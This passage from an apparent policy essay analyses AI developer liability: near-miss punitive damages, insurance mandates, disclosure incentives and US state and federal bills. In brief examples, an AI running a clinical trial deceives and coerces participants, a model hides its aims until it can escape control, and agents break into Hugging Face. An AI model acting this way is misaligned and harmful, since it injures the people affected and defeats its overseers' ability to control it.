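This problem is acute for the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because its strict liability begins only when harm is catastrophic. The bill would still deter a wealthy developer from causing a $2 billion disaster, but it adds little deterrence against a $2 trillion one. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists neither an insurance requirement nor damages for near misses, the two remedies Weil proposes.

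### Weil's near-miss damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) calls a risk "uninsurable" if the harm would be so large that no court could enforce a damages award for it. The company might be bankrupt, the courts might have stopped working, or everyone might be dead. Weil proposed making developers pay for such risks before the disaster happens. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, pay punitive damages after near misses, and have to carry liability insurance.

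A near miss is a harm small enough to compensate, resulting from a failure that could have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers for a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The system pursued its goal by means its operators never wanted, and they could not have been sure beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

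Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example of punitive damages based on the risk of a catastrophe that did not occur. Suppose 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and a $20 million share of the $2 billion as punitive damages. Weil proposes that legislatures divert part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

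In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also prevent the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the first risk also halve the second, EP is 1. If they cut the second by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
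- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

N is the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system. Weil suggests that experts could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each and how likely each would be. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N.

A developer also has to consider how likely a near miss is. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the award must be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay $100 million. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, that award is 1,000 times the compensation.

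Weil is inconsistent about this step. His formula produces the $10 billion award if CT is the compensable harm the developer should have expected beforehand, which is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. But he also says to estimate CT by working out how much compensable harm the system actually did. CT is then $10 million and the award is only $100 million, so the developer expects to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because its $2 billion award is large enough only if a near miss was certain.

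### Legal obstacles

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which the Second Restatement describes as an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others." A careful developer has neither, so under current law it could be strictly liable for compensation without owing punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it knowingly released a dangerous model and then argued that it had no way to make the model safer. That reasoning would cover some near misses, but not one that surprised a developer after thorough testing.

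Weil would drop the requirement. It is meant partly to express disapproval, whereas he thinks punitive damages should make up for cases in which compensation deters too little. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he admitted that courts were unlikely to agree. Courts had not followed a similar argument that Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, made long before. Weil thinks state legislatures are more promising because they can change the rule by statute.

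But the Constitution limits punitive damages even when a statute authorizes them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award where compensation was $1 million. It said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the Due Process Clause. Awards of 1,000 times the compensation, or the 200 times in Weil's clinical trial, are far outside that range.

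*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a worse problem for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. Courts may consider potential harm, but the Court said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost none of the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be parties to the lawsuit over the near miss.

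Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that a statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. This is a reasonable answer to *State Farm*, which rested partly on notice. It is a much weaker answer to *Philip Morris*, because advance warning would not change the rule against using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a civil penalty, although the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

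### When near misses fail to deter

Even if the awards were legal, developers might be unable to pay them. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay a $10 billion award. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, it expects to lose at most $50 million, which is half the expected harm it should pay for. The gap is much larger for human extinction. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to $80 billion of expected harm. Few developers could pay that even if a near miss were certain.

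Some disasters might come without a near miss. A terrorist who tries to make a pathogen with a model's help and fails may injure nobody, so nobody can sue. A capable model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it was likely to succeed. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his proposal would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He says elsewhere that he sees no strong reason to expect such cases to be common. He also points out that his proposal can work without near misses, as long as developers expect that they might happen.

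Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a developer could train a system never to deceive patients in clinical trials without removing its underlying tendency to deceive. Weil addresses this with the ratio EP/EA, which gives larger awards for injuries that developers would prevent mainly by making their systems safer overall. He also notes that, under his formula, a developer that makes near misses less harmful without reducing the catastrophic risk still owes the same expected punitive damages, unless it eliminates compensable harm altogether.

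Bankruptcy undermines this second safeguard. Suppose the developer with $5 billion cuts the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The correct award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, but the developer still cannot lose more than $5 billion. Hiding the warning signs would therefore reduce its expected payment from $50 million to $5 million.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that juries' estimates would vary so widely that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that juries' errors are acceptable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, and that regulators have to estimate the same risks with less information. Any policy does need some estimate of the risk, but random errors do not cancel out if the defendant can go bankrupt. An award that is $20 billion too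 low saves the developer $20 billion, while one that is $20 billion too high may cost it nothing extra.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could help by making developers pay for risks in advance. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A regulator might estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy it only after buying that much insurance or raising enough capital to pay for the harm. This would also restrain developers who underestimate the danger, because an insurer would have to agree with their estimate.

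If insurers could cover the full $200 billion in Ramakrishnan's example and price it accurately, the premium would be about $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability. But Weil said in the 2024 interview that policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion. With that much accurately priced cover on top of its own $5 billion, the developer would choose the advanced regime, which is about the same improvement as a negligence rule requiring that regime would produce.

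Insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, addressed to a California working group that had suggested insurance as a policy tool. A liability policy pays what the developer owes, so if the developer would owe nothing, the insurer has little reason to charge for the risk. Punitive damages pose a further difficulty for Weil because several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against them.

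Weil has kept the main parts of his plan. In a February 2026 talk, he again combined strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements (Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026). The revised paper, now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil also defended insurance against proposals to let developers choose private auditors. An auditor paid by a developer has a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer risks its own money.

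Scholars have long disagreed about whether insurers make their customers safer. Insurance gives people less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard, so insurers improve safety only if their inspections and pricing outweigh that effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for research, but also insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on experience with cybersecurity to make a skeptical case about insurers' effect on AI safety.

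Trout concludes that insurers could improve safety at frontier developers, but only if the government designs the insurance requirement carefully. The requirement should cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and leave out routine ones. Ideally, a single specialized insurer would cover the few major developers, who would own it together as a mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. With no rivals, the mutual would have one less reason to underprice its coverage, but its owners would be the companies it was supposed to restrain. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the research.

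Insurers offer little of this cover now. State regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it. They call policies written specifically for AI "tiny bits" of insurance, but expect them to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

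That forecast is plausible for chatbot errors and failed software, but catastrophes are harder to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses criteria that include whether insurers can assess a loss's probability and severity, and whether the maximum loss has a limit. An engineered epidemic meets neither criterion well. The entire American cyber insurance business is about a thousandth of the size of the $16 trillion estimate of COVID's cost.

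### Shared funds and government backing

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operator's insurance also pays claims against its suppliers, so the cost falls on one party. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation victims need.

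*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on this precedent to propose clear liability and mandatory insurance for AI developers. Weil rejects the nuclear model because taxpayers or victims bear the losses above the cap. He argues that this was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. His objection is strong if the cap is lower than what a developer could pay. A cap near the developer's total assets would change much less, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose.

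A shared fund could also give developers a reason to watch one another. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what the responsible company can pay. Each would then lose money if a rival caused a disaster it couldn't cover. The fund would still be small compared with the worst disasters, since five companies of equal size can pay only five times as much as one. Careful companies would also have to pay for careless ones, and might struggle to inspect a competitor that guards its trade secrets.

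Trout's other 2024 paper proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies cannot. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the chance of various disasters. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if people expect most others to be honest. Developers would take part in the survey, but the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

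This plan avoids two weaknesses of near-miss damages. Developers would pay before anything went wrong, so it could work for disasters that come without warning, and no jury would have to impose a ruinous award. But Trout criticizes the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators for similar protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and so did not reward other precautions. The AI fee could have the same flaw, because Trout recommends basing it on the amount of computing used, and the sample survey question is about the risk from a model of a given size. For the fee to reward good safeguards, the experts would also have to judge how well each developer protects its own models.

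## Does liability make developers test and disclose risks, or is regulation needed?

Courts, insurers and regulators need to know how dangerous a model is and how well its developer has protected it. Most of that information comes from tests that developers run on their own models. The threat of lawsuits gives developers reasons to run these tests and publish the results, but also reasons not to.

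### Test records in court

Both kinds of reason appear in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 California case over the suicide of a teenage boy who had confided in ChatGPT. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that its published scorecard showed the model had passed. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. The company's records would help its defense if they show careful testing, but would help the family if they show that staff objected.

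Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would rather keep private. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence cases are especially likely to do this. To prove carelessness, plaintiffs have to find out how the company made its decisions, and what they find can damage its reputation. Under strict liability, they have less need for this evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks arguments of this kind have some force, but he points out that plaintiffs would still look for evidence of bad conduct because it tends to increase damages.

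If a developer's own tests reveal a danger, the results may help plaintiffs prove that its model caused their injuries. They also show that the developer knew about the risk, which can support punitive damages. A developer that foresees this and thinks only of its legal exposure may therefore avoid running a test, writing down a concern or investigating further. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test their products and report the results.

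Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was at fault gains less from ignorance, but evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

Suppose a strictly liable developer could run a free test for a flaw that has a 10% chance of being present. The flaw would cause $10 million of harm on average and cost $5 million to fix. Without the test, victims would have only a 30% chance of proving that the model injured them, so the developer expects to pay $300,000 (10% × $10 million × 30%). If the test revealed the flaw, their chance would rise to 90%, and the developer would fix the flaw to avoid $9 million in expected liability. Testing would therefore cost the developer $500,000 on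 average (10% × $5 million). The developer saves $200,000 on average by not testing, even though spending the $500,000 would prevent $1 million of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of open-weight models. The developer has no logs of how people use published weights, so victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Both liability rules therefore encourage developers to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, however, a jury might find that publishing the weights was careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

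### Making it costly not to look

Legislatures could change these incentives. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or telling courts to treat such records as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan, one of the coauthors, lists stronger measures in his 2026 article. A developer that has wrongfully injured someone could face:

- extra damages or penalties if it did not discover and disclose the incident, or did not make a reasonable effort to;
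- extra damages or penalties if it had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk periodically;
- personal liability for its directors and officers if it caused a catastrophe without having hired such experts;
- extra damages, penalties or personal liability if it caused a catastrophe that might not have happened had it used a precaution that a comparable developer was using.

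These rules would raise the financial cost of not knowing about risks, but he doubts they would be enough. They apply only after a plaintiff wins, so a developer could still hope that nobody would trace the harm to its model. Executives also could not afford to cover the damage from a catastrophe, although they might take more care to protect their own fortunes than the company's.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues are more hopeful about voluntary records, arguing that good documentation makes AI safer and protects responsible developers in court. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. They would expand the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, so that developers record how they weighed safety against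 other goals and why. A federal body could certify developers that follow these practices, with a cap on liability as the reward.

Their examples support compulsory documentation better than voluntary documentation. Aviation software makers keep detailed records because regulators want to see them before approving an aircraft. A developer that chooses to keep such records gives plaintiffs evidence that a less careful rival never creates. The liability cap would offset this disadvantage, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

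### When a claim of safety creates liability

Publishing reassuring results also carries legal risk. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints cite the age rating OpenAI chose for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

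A state that sues over deception usually has an easier case to prove than an injured person. It has to show that the company misled consumers, but generally not that a particular careless decision caused a particular injury. These suits could therefore make developers more careful about what they claim. They could also make developers claim less, because a company that publishes no safety results cannot be accused of exaggerating them.

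The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Suing a developer for testing dangerously is reasonable. But after seeing OpenAI's admissions used against it, other developers may decide to say as little as possible about tests that go wrong, even though the public and rival developers can learn a lot from them.

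### Shavell's four criteria

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave four criteria for choosing between the two.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage when they understand a risk better than the government does. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, but even they do not understand some of the worst risks well, such as a model escaping human control. Liability can discourage developers from learning more about these risks, while a regulator could compare confidential test results from all of them.

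**Ability to pay.** Regulation has an advantage when the harm could exceed a company's assets, as it would in the worst AI disasters. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment would have little left to lose, so it might gamble on an even riskier model, hoping to earn enough before the case ends to survive.

Liability deters a company less if victims are unlikely to sue it successfully, which is another reason to favor regulation. An AI-assisted epidemic, for example, might be very hard to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a pathogen's maker had used a particular model would be even harder.

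Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only when someone sues, while regulators also have to supervise companies that never hurt anyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Even an expensive inspection program would cost little compared with what they spend on training.

The criteria favor regulation for catastrophes much more than for everyday chatbot injuries, where the developer can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. In a separate 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set a minimum that even a company that couldn't pay damages must meet, and liability gives other companies a reason to do more.

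### Centerpiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until the United States has adequate regulation, and support that regulation once it exists. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation, partly because how well liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. The developers most willing to release a powerful model may be those that most underestimate its risks, and regulation can require them to take precautions anyway.

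Weil wants to rely mainly on tort law. He contrasts AI with carbon emissions, where a tax works well because officials can measure each ton. The danger of an AI model is harder to measure, but he thinks courts can often trace the harm it does. He also argues that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices but bad at making companies invent new ones. Under strict liability, a developer profits from inventing any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents.

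*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that regulation requires people to agree in advance about how large the risks are, which they do not. Liability, by contrast, costs a developer little if its models turn out to be harmless and a lot if they do not. This is a good argument about ordinary harms, but for catastrophes, Weil's near-miss damages and insurance requirements depend on some of the same contested risk estimates.

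Weil accepts that tort law leaves some gaps. A developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights, no matter how much it would owe in damages. Courts also cannot hold a developer liable for its indirect effects. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous model in response, nobody could successfully sue Meta. Weil would use some direct regulation in both areas.

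Ramakrishnan has moved toward supporting regulation. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI," he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he says that they are now emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

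### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have combined a duty of care with regulation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, secure their weights, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

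Developers already owe reasonable care under negligence law, but no one can sue for damages until someone has been injured. California's SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general seek penalties once a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. It also would have explicitly required developers to guard against helping others cause critical harm, while courts may disagree about whether negligence law requires this. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented the risks, so a thorough record would have counted in the developer's favor.

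Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said the bill mostly required precautions that leading developers had already promised to take. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Critics argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and that nobody would publish model weights if they could be held liable for what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

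A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not require outside audits.

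New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law after amendments brought the two closer. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect at the start of 2027.

Victims cannot sue under either law's safety rules, but they can sue for negligence and cite a violation as evidence. Both laws make it harder for a developer to protect itself by staying silent. But a developer largely decides what its safety plan promises, and a vague plan is easier to follow and harder for a plaintiff to use. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies more willing to file them.

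### Safe harbors

Obeying safety regulations is normally evidence that a company took care, but a court can still find the company negligent. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Some laws offer a weaker version, such as a presumption of reasonable care that the plaintiff can rebut.

An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if a private organization approved by the attorney general had certified its AI model. The bill did not pass that year. SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

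A safe harbor can solve the evidence problem, because a developer has less reason to fear its own test results if passing an honest audit protects it from liability. But the developer then has no legal reason to do more than the audit requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could keep safety practices from improving while the science is still at an early stage. The danger is greatest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, or if it gets protection just by publishing a plan. A more cautious law could offer only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, and withdraw it if the developer concealed a risk or ignored the auditor's findings.

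Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who is skeptical of tort liability, proposed two safe harbors in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In one, developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for strong limits on liability. The other would protect developers who follow industry best practices, while those who depart from them would risk being sued. He worries that judges will otherwise keep expanding liability, as they did for physical products in the twentieth century, and stifle the software industry. He also compares tort litigation to a casino because a few plaintiffs win huge awards while most get little.

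In the long term, Ball would prefer AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers. The contracts could promise to compensate outsiders, but outsiders would have no say in the terms. He accepts that such contracts would not handle a disaster like an accidental pandemic, and he thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent one.

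### Federal preemption

Congress could override state law, including state tort law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, defended the moratorium. According to Weil's summary, Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt small developers most, and that state judges and officials lack the expertise to apply them consistently.

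Weil replies that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state. He says strict liability would cause even less trouble because it doesn't require specific precautions, which could vary from state to state. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, under which a developer could be liable if its model did something that would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen it. Weil is right that fifty such laws would be easier to follow than fifty sets of testing rules, but they could still differ in which models they covered and what damages they allowed, which would matter to an insurer. Weil is open to a federal liability law but objects to removing state law before Congress has replaced it.

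In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably block a state law imposing strict liability on frontier developers but leave ordinary negligence law in force, since negligence law doesn't target any particular group.

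Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by September 29, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

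Other members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue under one national law. States could keep stronger protections. A House Democrat's later draft would also help injured people sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

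After the Hugging Face incident, Hawley announced another bill, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it left state negligence law in place. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by October 1 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). At a Senate hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm had urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

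The effect of the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar plan on victims would depend on wording the senators had not published when the talks stalled. If the plan overrode only state AI statutes, victims could use a breach of the federal duty as strong evidence of negligence. If it also overrode state tort law and left enforcement to the government, they might be unable to sue.
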